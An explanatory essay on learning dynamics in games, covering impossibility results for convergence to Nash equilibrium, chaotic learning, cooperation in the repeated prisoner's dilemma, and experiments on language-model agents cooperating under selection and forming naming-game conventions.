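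Even regret matching guarantees less than a Nash equilibrium. The frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria but need not settle on any one of them. Hart and Mas-Colell note that the frequencies either converge to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises or fall outside the set infinitely often, though ever closer to it.

### Two impossibility theorems

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no learning rule in a large class reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorem covers uncoupled, deterministic rules that change strategies smoothly in continuous time, with no memory beyond the current strategies. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. The replicator dynamics and most simple models of reinforcement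 are uncoupled.

One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. If player 1 drifts to 51 per cent for its first action while the others stay at 50, a convergent rule ought to push it back. But if one of player 3's two winning outcomes had a payoff about 4 per cent higher, the drifted state would be the equilibrium, and the rule would have to leave player 1 where it is. Only player 3's payoffs differ between the two games, so an uncoupled rule must treat player 1 the same way in both and cannot correct the drift. The same argument applies to the other two players, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small disturbances then grow.

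This helps to explain why zero-sum and potential games are exceptions. In two-player games of these types, a player's own payoffs contain information about the other's, so the restriction hinders learning less. Randomness also helps. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can almost surely reach a Nash equilibrium in which no one randomises, if the game has one.

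In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction on information, so their theorem applies even to rules that use every player's payoffs. It assumes that the rule is deterministic and continuous, and that play stays at a Nash equilibrium once it gets there. Convergence here means that some continuous measure of distance from equilibrium falls steadily until play reaches equilibrium. They found a two-player game, with three actions per player, in which no such rule converges from every starting point.

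The obstacle is that the Nash equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the space of all strategy pairs has no hole. For play to move steadily towards the loop from every starting point, the region around the loop would need to have the same basic shape as the whole space, and it doesn't. The definition of convergence matters because some rules do eventually bring every path in this game to an equilibrium. But under those rules, arbitrarily small errors could repeatedly carry play away from the loop and back to it, so no measure of distance from the loop can fall steadily.

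The game is also degenerate, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Almost any small change to the payoffs would leave an odd number of isolated equilibria. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. But this requires computing the equilibrium first, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general.

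Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, conjecture that if any learning rule that converges to Nash equilibria had steps that were easy to compute in every game, then finding Nash equilibria would be easy too. Most complexity theorists doubt that it is. The paper proves the conjecture for rules that move straight toward an equilibrium. A single step of such a rule gives a line that passes through an equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. The paper also proves related results for two other families of rules, but the general conjecture remains open.

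### Chaos

Learners that never converge may cycle regularly or behave chaotically. In chaotic play, nearly identical starting points lead to very different paths, so play can't be predicted far ahead. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in 2002 when two players learned a generalised version of rock-paper-scissors. According to their abstract, quoted in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), this was the first demonstration of chaos in learning a basic two-person game. In the zero-sum version, the path could be simple or complex depending on where the players started.

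*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studied two-player games with many actions and random payoffs. Some pairs of learners settled on fixed strategies, others followed repeating cycles, and others behaved so chaotically that their strategies were effectively random. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the work to more players. Each player keeps a score for every action. At each step, the player multiplies the score by 1 − α and adds the action's expected payoff against the others' current strategies, so a larger α makes the player forget past payoffs faster. A softmax then turns the scores into the probabilities of choosing each action.

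In examples with three players, 20 actions each and moderately competitive payoffs, play settled when the rate of forgetting, α, was 0.1, followed a long cycle at 0.038 and was chaotic at 0.037. At 0.01, the probability of a given action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰ over time. Forgetting stabilises play because it pulls every player towards choosing at random, so when players forget quickly, the state they settle in need not be a Nash equilibrium.

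Using an approximate calculation for games with very many actions, Sanders and colleagues found that the range of settings in which learning always reaches a single fixed point shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity. They conclude that chaos and other complex behaviour may be the norm in complicated games with many players. They compared the calculation with simulations of smaller games, but could not test it directly on large ones, since a game with ten players and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs.

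These results don't show that large populations of agents are usually chaotic. In the games studied, each player's payoff depends on what every other player does, but a million agents that meet in random pairs are still playing a two-player game. Real payoffs also aren't random. Agents that all benefit from agreeing have strongly aligned interests, and Galla and Farmer found many stable fixed points for long-memory learners with positively correlated payoffs.

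Learning speed can matter even in very small games. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three step-by-step models that all approach the replicator dynamics as their steps shrink. With larger steps, the models could behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) includes an example with two groups of equal size, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. The population converges at low learning rates and becomes unstable or chaotic as both rates rise. A proof that the continuous-time equation converges therefore does not guarantee that agents learning in large steps will converge.

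### Is an approximate or average equilibrium enough?

Many applications do not need an exact equilibrium. An approximate one, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies, might work just as well. Milionis and colleagues extended their theorem to this case, for values of ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The extension covers more than isolated games, but it assumes that play stops at every approximate equilibrium. This is a strong assumption, because a learner at an approximate equilibrium may still be able to improve. The extension also excludes random rules. Even a rule that jumps to random strategies will eventually land close to an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long. Hart and Mas-Colell mention uncoupled rules that stay near Nash equilibria most of the time but keep leaving them, which would be enough for many purposes.

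When only long-run payoffs matter, good average payoffs may be enough, even if learning never settles. Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) give conditions under which a common family of learning rules achieves an average total payoff at least as high as that of a Nash equilibrium. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, report stable and efficient cycles in groups of people playing a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of others.

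An average is much less useful to someone who has to act in the next round. An outsider who noticed the run of 297 rocks could have won nearly all of those rounds by playing paper, although the record looked almost perfectly balanced. Milionis and colleagues (2022) cite research showing that strong guarantees about averages can hold even when play is periodic or chaotic.

*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes that learning leads to the set of chain recurrent states, rather than to Nash equilibria. A state is chain recurrent if play can return to it by following the learning rule with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Fixed points and the states on closed loops are chain recurrent. A theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978 guarantees that every continuous, deterministic learning rule on a game's bounded space of mixed strategies converges to the set of such states.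 This guarantee can be uninformative. Under the replicator dynamics in rock-paper-scissors, for example, every possible mix of the three actions is chain recurrent, so the theorem rules out none of them.

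## What does repeated interaction make possible?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, agents that seek high payoffs both defect and get 1 each. If the same two agents expect to meet again, each can base its next choice on the other's last one, which can be enough to sustain cooperation. The payoff table stays the same, but repetition gives the agents new strategies, and some of these form equilibria that don't exist in a single round.

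### Retaliation and the weight of the future

Suppose the match continues after each round with probability δ. (The calculation is the same if the match never ends and δ is how much an agent values the next round compared with the present one.) Both agents follow grim trigger, meaning each cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever.

The match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so two cooperating agents expect 3/(1 − δ) each. An agent that defects at the start gets 5. Its partner then defects in every later round, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 1 per round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

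3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Milder retaliation needs a higher δ to deter defection. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Against it, an agent can defect once and then restore mutual cooperation by cooperating in the next round, which yields 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. This benefits the agent unless δ is at least 2/3.

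The agents must also be unsure when the match will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Constant defection remains an equilibrium however large δ is, because an agent that cooperates with a constant defector gets 0 instead of 1. As Skyrms showed, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of stag hunt. Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs, play a whole match with each partner, and either follow grim trigger or always defect. With δ at 0.9, two grim-trigger agents expect 30 each and two defectors expect 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector expects 14 and its partner 9. Grim trigger then earns more on average once it makes up more than 1/17 (about 6 per cent)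 of the population. With δ at 0.75 the threshold is 20 per cent, and at 0.5 grim trigger never earns more. Raising δ widens cooperation's basin of attraction but doesn't eliminate defection's.

### Almost anything can last

Game theorists knew in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, that repetition creates a great many equilibria, so they call the result the folk theorem. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the field, sets out its two conditions. Average payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by some mixture of the outcomes in the table. They are individually rational if every player gets at least as much as it could secure against the worst the others could do. In this prisoner's dilemma that amount is 1, which an agent can always get by defecting. The folk theorem states that if the players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that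 give each of them more than this amount are the average payoffs of some equilibrium.

Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose one agent cooperates in every round while the other cooperates twice and then defects three times, over and over. The first agent's payoff averages 1.2 per round and the second's averages 4.2. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. The exploited agent would then get 1 per round, so it does better to keep cooperating if δ is close enough to 1.

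According to the theorem, full cooperation, taking turns, exploitation and permanent conflict can all last, so it doesn't determine which of these patterns two agents will reach. To predict that, we also need to know how the agents learn, where they start and which strategies they consider. A cooperative outcome also isn't always good for everyone else, since rival sellers could use the same threat of retaliation to keep prices high.

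### Cooperation among strangers

Grim trigger works because the victim of a defection meets the culprit again. In a large population of anonymous agents whose partners change every round, a defector could simply move on. (Repeated random pairing is less of a problem in the naming game, where agents only have to match names and nobody gains by cheating.)

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only what has happened to itself. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, and from then on defects against everyone. Its later partners do the same, so the number of defectors nearly doubles each round until cooperation has collapsed. The first defector therefore loses the benefits of future cooperation, and an agent that cares enough about those benefits does better not to defect first.

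In a larger population, punishment takes longer to reach the first defector. Half the population is defecting after nine or ten rounds if there are 1,000 agents, and after about 19 if there are a million. With the payoffs above, and considering only the average spread of defection, δ must be about 0.93 to deter the first defection among 1,000 agents and about 0.965 among a million, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair.

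That increase is fairly slow, and mistakes seem to be the bigger problem, since one accidental defection can end cooperation across the whole community. Ellison (1994) argued in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* that contagious punishment "need not be extraordinarily fragile". In his version, cooperation survives small amounts of noise, stays nearly efficient and does not require excessive patience.

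Wolitzky is more doubtful. He argues that once agents are slightly unsure what kind of agents they are dealing with, a community must punish particular individuals, which requires extensive information and communication. I think the two positions are compatible because they concern different disturbances.

A community can recover from an occasional mistake, but an agent that always defects sets off a new collapse as soon as the last one ends. If one agent in a thousand always defects, the chance that a group contains no such agent is 99 per cent for a group of ten, but less than one in 20,000 for a group of 10,000.

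Reputation helps because it directs punishment at the culprit. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that small groups can watch their members and punish or exclude them directly, while large groups know less about past behaviour. A public record supplies that information. Kandori's second result is that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label that a fixed rule updates after each meeting. For example, an agent might get a bad label for defecting against a partner with a good label, but not for defecting against one with a bad label. A faulty agent then loses its partners' cooperation, while the other agents keep cooperating with each other.

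Records also have weaknesses. Wolitzky describes how someone with a bad rating on an online marketplace can leave and return under a new name. One remedy is to give newcomers worse terms at first, which makes starting over less attractive. Honest ratings are also hard to get. On eBay, sellers used to retaliate against buyers who rated them badly, and in 2008 the company switched to a system in which only sellers receive ratings.

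### Axelrod's tournaments

In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which drew 14 and 63 entries. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both tournaments. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to outscore its partner, and it is simple. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner within a match, because it defects only after the partner has, but it won overall by scoring fairly well with nearly every program.

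*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 repeats of the tournament, run by restoring the surviving Fortran programs. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the repeats. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit for tat but has ways to break out of mutual retaliation, won about 31 per cent, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. The original runner-up dropped to twelfth place. Its code contained a bug, but nobody knows whether the bug affected the original result.

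A more important correction is that the other entries suited tit for tat very well. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, in sixteenth place. Most of the top places went to programs that researchers had trained with machine learning, which seemed to gain from exploiting weaker opponents.

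Tit for tat also does badly when agents make errors. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second error can leave them both defecting. Over a long enough match, all four combinations of moves become equally common and the average falls to 2.25 points, however rare the errors are. When Knight and colleagues gave each move in the original field a 1 per cent chance of flipping, average cooperation fell to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

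Even without errors, defectors can eventually invade a population of tit-for-tat agents. Agents that always cooperate earn just as much as tit-for-tat agents in this population, so they can spread by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can spread by exploiting them.

### Language models under selection

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments of this kind and added selection. Each of the main tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies of each of ten hand-written strategies, two agents running an OpenAI model and two running a Google Gemini model. Before every move, a model received a prompt containing the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after the current round, and an instruction to maximise its total score. In each of five phases, every agent played every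 other agent, and strategies with above-average scores then gained copies at the expense of the rest. The table shows the results for the newer pair of models.

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation, GPT-4o mini | Copies in last phase (Gemini, GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2, 3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2, 2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16, 0 |

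Gemini's cooperation collapsed on the side of the 0.5 threshold where theory predicts it should. GPT-4o mini cooperated more as the expected number of future rounds fell, and it died out after two phases. The two models still had almost the same average score per move in that tournament, 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. This is probably because GPT-4o mini's average covers only the early phases, when some opponents still cooperated, while Gemini's also includes the later phases, when nearly all of them defected.

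In a further tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros matched four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku with two simpler strategies. Each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last. All three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of their moves.

Each condition ran only once, so chance may explain the smaller differences. The paper calls the 25 per cent condition an equilibrium "sweet spot" because the mix of strategies in the table's middle row never changed. But the selection rule rounds each strategy's number of copies to a whole number, so a strategy with two copies keeps exactly two as long as its score is between about 13 per cent below average and 12 per cent above. The mix may therefore have stayed the same more because of rounding than because incentives were balanced.

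Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write whole strategies, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and turned these into Python programs. Populations of 12 agents then played matches of 1,000 rounds. Each agent had a fixed attitude and drew a strategy with that attitude for each match. After each set of matches, a copy of one agent, picked with a probability proportional to its score, replaced another agent picked at random, until only one attitude remained. If all agents scored the same, an attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share of the population.

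*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of runs with the basic prompt that ended with only aggressive agents. In the noisy condition, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Equal start | Start with 8 of 12 aggressive | The same, with noise |
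|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 22 | 52 |
| Expected by chance | 33 | 67 | 67 |

The end state strongly affects how often agents cooperate. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in nearly every round, while its aggressive strategies did so in only 30 per cent.

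The payoffs explain GPT-4o's 66 per cent. Its aggressive strategies average 1.81 per round against one another, while cooperative strategies average only 1.55 against them, so aggression is the best reply to aggression. But cooperative strategies earn 3 per round against one another. The population starts with eight aggressive agents out of 12, and at that mix both kinds of agent average about 1.94 per round. The population is therefore on the boundary between two basins of attraction, and chance decides which one it ends up in. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies, cooperative agents start with an advantage of about 20 per cent.

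Willis and colleagues suggest that training models to follow human values may have given them a cooperative bias. Based on the numbers, I think the length of the matches matters at least as much.

 

Over 1,000 rounds, tit for tat earns more than constant defection once it makes up about one agent in 2,000, so selection would favour reciprocity whoever wrote the programs. Models differ in how well their aggressive strategies avoid endless mutual defection. When Willis and colleagues had the models criticise and rewrite their own strategies, the aggressive ones scored better. Zúñiga Bolívar found the same with all four newer models. However, he tested only one set of strategies per model and had each company's model write the code for its own strategies, so differences in coding skill may account for part of the gap between companies.

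Other studies apply selection to the models themselves or to the advice they pass on. *CoopEval* (2026) gave mixed populations of models several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation and used the replicator dynamics to shift the mix towards the better performers. The share of cooperative outcomes rose to between 90 and 100 per cent as models that occasionally defected, such as GPT-4o, became less common. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a contrasting result from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. That study used much larger populations and a different form of selection, and it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

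The earlier *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied a donor game with changing partners and reputation. Each agent started with 10 units, and in every round a donor decided how much to give a randomly chosen recipient, who received twice that amount. Giving nothing is best for the donor in a single round, but donors could see information about the recipient's past behavior. After each generation, the higher-scoring half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those running Gemini 1.5.

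Selection may not have caused these trends. A model might write a slightly more generous strategy each time it reads advice, whoever the advice comes from. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore includes a neutral condition, in which strategies pass between agents without selection.

### Could the models be remembering a famous game?

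The prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments appear in so many textbooks and articles that language models were almost certainly trained on descriptions of them. *CoopEval* found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma of all its games, and suggests that the reason may be the game's simplicity or its frequency in the training text. Willis and colleagues disguised the game, for instance as a negotiation over trade, and used no game-theoretic terms, but the models still seemed to recognise the structure and wrote the usual kinds of strategy.

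Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall alone doesn't explain their results, because matches ended at random, some opponents were unpredictable, and no published work covered how to play against these particular opponents. In a sample of the explanations the models wrote before moving, about three quarters or more mentioned how long the match might last, and a similar share discussed the opponent's likely strategy.

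This is good evidence against the idea that the models replayed memorised sequences of moves. It is much weaker evidence against the recall of general rules, since "defect when the match will probably end soon" is a textbook lesson and the prompt stated the probability. But recall alone cannot explain the results, because GPT-4o mini was presumably trained on the same textbooks as Gemini, yet it kept cooperating when the chance of another round was only one in four.

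A cleaner test would use a game that the models cannot recognise. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* comes close by not telling its agents the rules of the market they trade in. Agents cannot plan around rules they do not know, so if successful behaviour spreads further there than in the neutral condition, selection is the more likely cause.

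## Can language-model agents settle on a shared convention by themselves?

To study shared conventions, researchers use the naming game, in which agents score only by matching each other's arbitrary choices, such as which of ten letters to use. A language model can learn from textbooks how to play a prisoner's dilemma that is about to end, but not which letter a stranger will choose next. If a whole population still comes to use one letter, the agents must either have shared a preference from the start or have reached agreement by interacting.

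### The minimal naming game

Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher, developed the naming game in the 1990s to study how robots and programs could build a common vocabulary without being given one. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006), which Steels co-wrote, reduced the game to a few rules. Each agent keeps a list of names for an object, and all lists start empty. At every step, two random agents meet, one as speaker and one as hearer. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't have the name, it adds it to its list. If the hearer already has it, the meeting is a success and both agents delete all their other names.

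The agents keep no record of which names have worked best, yet they always end up with a single name. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the number of different names rises to about 500. For a long time, agents mostly collect synonyms and rarely succeed, until one name suddenly displaces the rest.

The case of two names shows why one of them wins. Let a be the share of agents that have only name A, b the share that have only B, and c the share that have both. When an A-only speaker meets a hearer with both names, the hearer drops B, and A gains an agent. This happens with probability ac, and the corresponding gain for B with probability bc. All other kinds of meeting affect the two names equally on average. A's lead over B therefore changes by

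c(a − b)

agents per meeting. Whichever name is ahead tends to pull further ahead as long as some agents know both. An even split is an equilibrium, but an unstable one, and chance decides which name gets the first advantage.

Baronchelli and colleagues also give a short proof that the agents are certain to reach consensus eventually. From any state, one agent could speak twice to each of the others, using the same name every time. The first meeting would ensure that the hearer has the name, and the second would delete all other names. With 24 agents, this takes 46 meetings. The sequence is very unlikely, but its probability is above zero, so the chance that no such sequence occurs shrinks to zero as play continues. Once every agent has only that name, the rules of the game cannot change it.

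The proof does not apply to language models, because they choose their words partly at random and can abandon a name that everyone uses. Experiments are needed to find out whether they reach consensus.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In each encounter, two random agents simultaneously chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

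If a share x of an agent's potential partners uses a letter, choosing that letter earns the agent 150x − 50 points on average. The agent therefore loses an average of 35 points per encounter when all ten letters are equally common and gains 100 when everyone uses the same letter. Universal use of any one letter is a strict equilibrium, and all ten equilibria are equally good.

Before each choice, an agent received a prompt with the rules, the available letters in a new random order, and both players' choices and points from its last five encounters. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asked what Player 1 should choose. It didn't mention a population, so the agent saw the choices of several other agents as if they came from one partner. The agent had to give its answer before its reasons, so that its written reasoning could not influence the choice.

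The experiment used Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion weights, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matches were rare at first, and several letters were about equally popular before one took over. The groups reached consensus by about population round 15 (population rounds count encounters relative to group size) with every model except Llama 2, the least advanced of the four. The minimal naming game followed a similar curve. Groups also reached consensus with all 26 letters to choose from, and with as many as 200 agents.

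No agent was rewarded for agreement across the group, so the designers did not build the global pattern into the incentives. The agents had no reason to think anyone existed beyond Player 2, so they lacked the shared expectations that Lewis required, and the result is a convention only in the looser sense.

### One agent's first three encounters

Ashery and colleagues studied how agreement forms by limiting the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recording which one a Llama 3.1 agent chose when given different memories. With an empty memory, it chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with choosing at random.

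After one encounter, the agent almost always followed a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift. It kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a failure. With only two letters, switching after a failure is the same as copying the partner. Averaged over the four possible memories, the agent chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, so it still had no clear preference for either letter.

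By the third encounter it did. The table shows the agent's choices after the eight most likely pairs of encounters. "Q–M" means the agent chose Q and its partner chose M. Each row compares a memory with the same memory after the two letters are swapped.

| Memory | Next choice | Mirror-image memory | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q–M, then M–Q | Q, 45.1% | M–Q, then Q–M | M, 84.8% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | M, 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | Q, 84.1% |
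| Q–M, then M–M | M, 100.0% | M–Q, then Q–Q | Q, 99.6% |
| Q–Q twice | Q, 98.9% | M–M twice | M, 99.9% |

If the letters were interchangeable for the model, the two percentages in each row would be equal, but in the first row they differ widely. An agent that has tried both letters and failed twice usually goes back to M if it began with M, but goes back to Q less than half the time if it began with Q. An agent is also more likely to give up Q than M after a success followed by a failure.

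The agent chooses M 56.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight memories. Agents that have failed twice (the first row) account for almost four fifths of the excess over 50 per cent.

A tilt of this size matters because matching amplifies it. If two agents each choose M with probability 0.563, they match on M about 32 per cent of the time and on Q about 19 per cent. Agents almost always keep a letter that has just produced a match, so more of them settle on M, and their next partners are more likely to meet it.

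Win-stay, lose-shift would not produce consensus by itself. If every agent followed the rule perfectly and remembered only its last encounter, an M agent and a Q agent that met would swap letters, while agents that matched would keep theirs. The number of agents using each letter would never change. The minimal naming game avoids this deadlock because only the hearer learns from a failure. Under win-stay, lose-shift, progress towards consensus has to come from departures from the rule, such as taking older encounters into account, and in Llama 3.1 these departures favour M.

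### A bias that single agents do not show

Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias, meaning that the group tends to settle on one option more often than its members choose it when tested alone. They ran 40 populations of each model with the letters Q and M.

| Model | Single agents choosing M with no memory | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
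| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

Llama 3 is the most convincing case because its individual agents chose M slightly less often than Q, yet every population settled on M. A small undetected preference for M in the first choice therefore cannot explain the result. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

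The bias also depends on the names. According to the supplement to the paper's 2024 preprint, Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, which could easily be chance. The researchers also tested pairs of random six-character strings, keeping only pairs for which a single agent had almost no preference. The populations still tended to favour one of the two strings.

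All four models here would have passed an ordinary bias test, in which a tester repeatedly has a fresh copy of the model choose. Testing Llama 3.1 after one encounter would also have been misleading, because it leaned slightly towards Q at that point. To predict the outcome, a tester needs to know how the model responds to each memory and how often each memory occurs, and that frequency depends on what the other agents do.

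In principle, one could work this out without running a population. With two letters and five remembered encounters, there are 1,024 possible full memories, and a program could simulate the group from the model's response to each. With ten letters there are ten billion, so running the population is much easier.

Agents can also reach a convention because they share a preference before they interact. When the pool included the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the populations. With the ten-letter pool, which left out A, single Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents preferred some letters over others, while Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preferences. Populations of all four models still settled on some letters more often than others, and some settled on letters that single agents had been less likely to choose at first.

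The fine-tuning that teaches chat models to follow instructions might have created the bias. The supplement therefore reports the early choices of the Llama 3.1 base model, which had no such training. It was neutral between two random strings at first but chose one of them 63 per cent of the time in the second encounter, so the bias can arise without fine-tuning. However, the base model did not follow win-stay, lose-shift. After a match on the less favoured string, it chose that string again only 46.6 per cent of the time. This suggests that fine-tuning helped to produce the rule, but the two versions of the model played with different names, which could also explain the difference.

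### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that these results may show much less than they seem to. They first point to a rule in the simulation code that cuts an agent's list of names to the winning one after a match. If the code removes the alternatives, the agent trivially repeats the winner.

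Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the agents may be recalling from their training data how such games usually go, a concern that also arises with the prisoner's dilemma. They gave the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge.

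Replacing letters with random strings does not remove the problem, because a model can still identify the kind of game from the payoffs. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model could have encountered, but researchers would need to show that the new game was worth studying. They add that people have a similar problem, citing evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes.

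*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the trimming rule as a standard part of the naming game, and argues that the interesting question is how pairs that have agreed on different names come to share one. To address the concern about training data, the three researchers asked eight models whether the prompt described a single opponent or a population. Every model answered "a single opponent" in all five trials. GPT-4.1 had told Barrie and Törnberg that rational players would "lock in" their first successful choice. If agents in a population did that, different pairs would lock in different names and the group would never agree.

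They also found that the preferred name differs between models, although nothing in the research literature favours M over Q. Llama 3.1 populations that started with everyone using Q moved to M without outside pressure, even though the advice they remembered would be to keep a choice that works. A large enough minority of agents that never changed their name could also overturn an established convention.

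The trimming objection is the weaker of the two. The paper describes an agent's memory as a record of encounters, including failures. In its table, agents that remembered a match followed by a failure usually changed letters, so a match did not commit them to the letter that had matched. A trimming rule that treats all letters alike also cannot explain why populations prefer M.

The training-data objection succeeds against the claim that the agents worked out for themselves the strategy of repeating a success. Models that recommend this strategy when asked may well use it in the game for the same reason, and the experiment cannot show otherwise. In an abstract posted in May 2025, Barrie and Törnberg make the stronger claim that leaked data explain the results better than emergence does. Their questions to the models do not establish this, because a model's ability to describe a game doesn't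 prove that it used this knowledge while playing.

The reply's argument about locking in also does not fully support its conclusion. It rules out agents that never abandon a successful name, but an agent can repeat a successful name and still switch after failures. Agents following ordinary advice for two players, such as "choose what your partner has chosen most often", would spread agreement through a group of strangers even if none of them knew that the group existed. Remembered advice may therefore supply each agent's rule, while the agents' encounters turn their separate choices into a shared one.

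The collective bias is harder to attribute to leaked research. The model's unequal treatment of Q and M must come from its training in some way, but the model could not have learned it from papers on naming games. This unequal treatment affects the group only through what agents remember of their interactions with one another.

### Repetitions with other models

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the findings need repeating. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game on 12 small open-weight models, including four from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 family, with the same numbers of agents, names and remembered encounters. Ten of the 12 usually formed a convention, and eight of those did so in every run.

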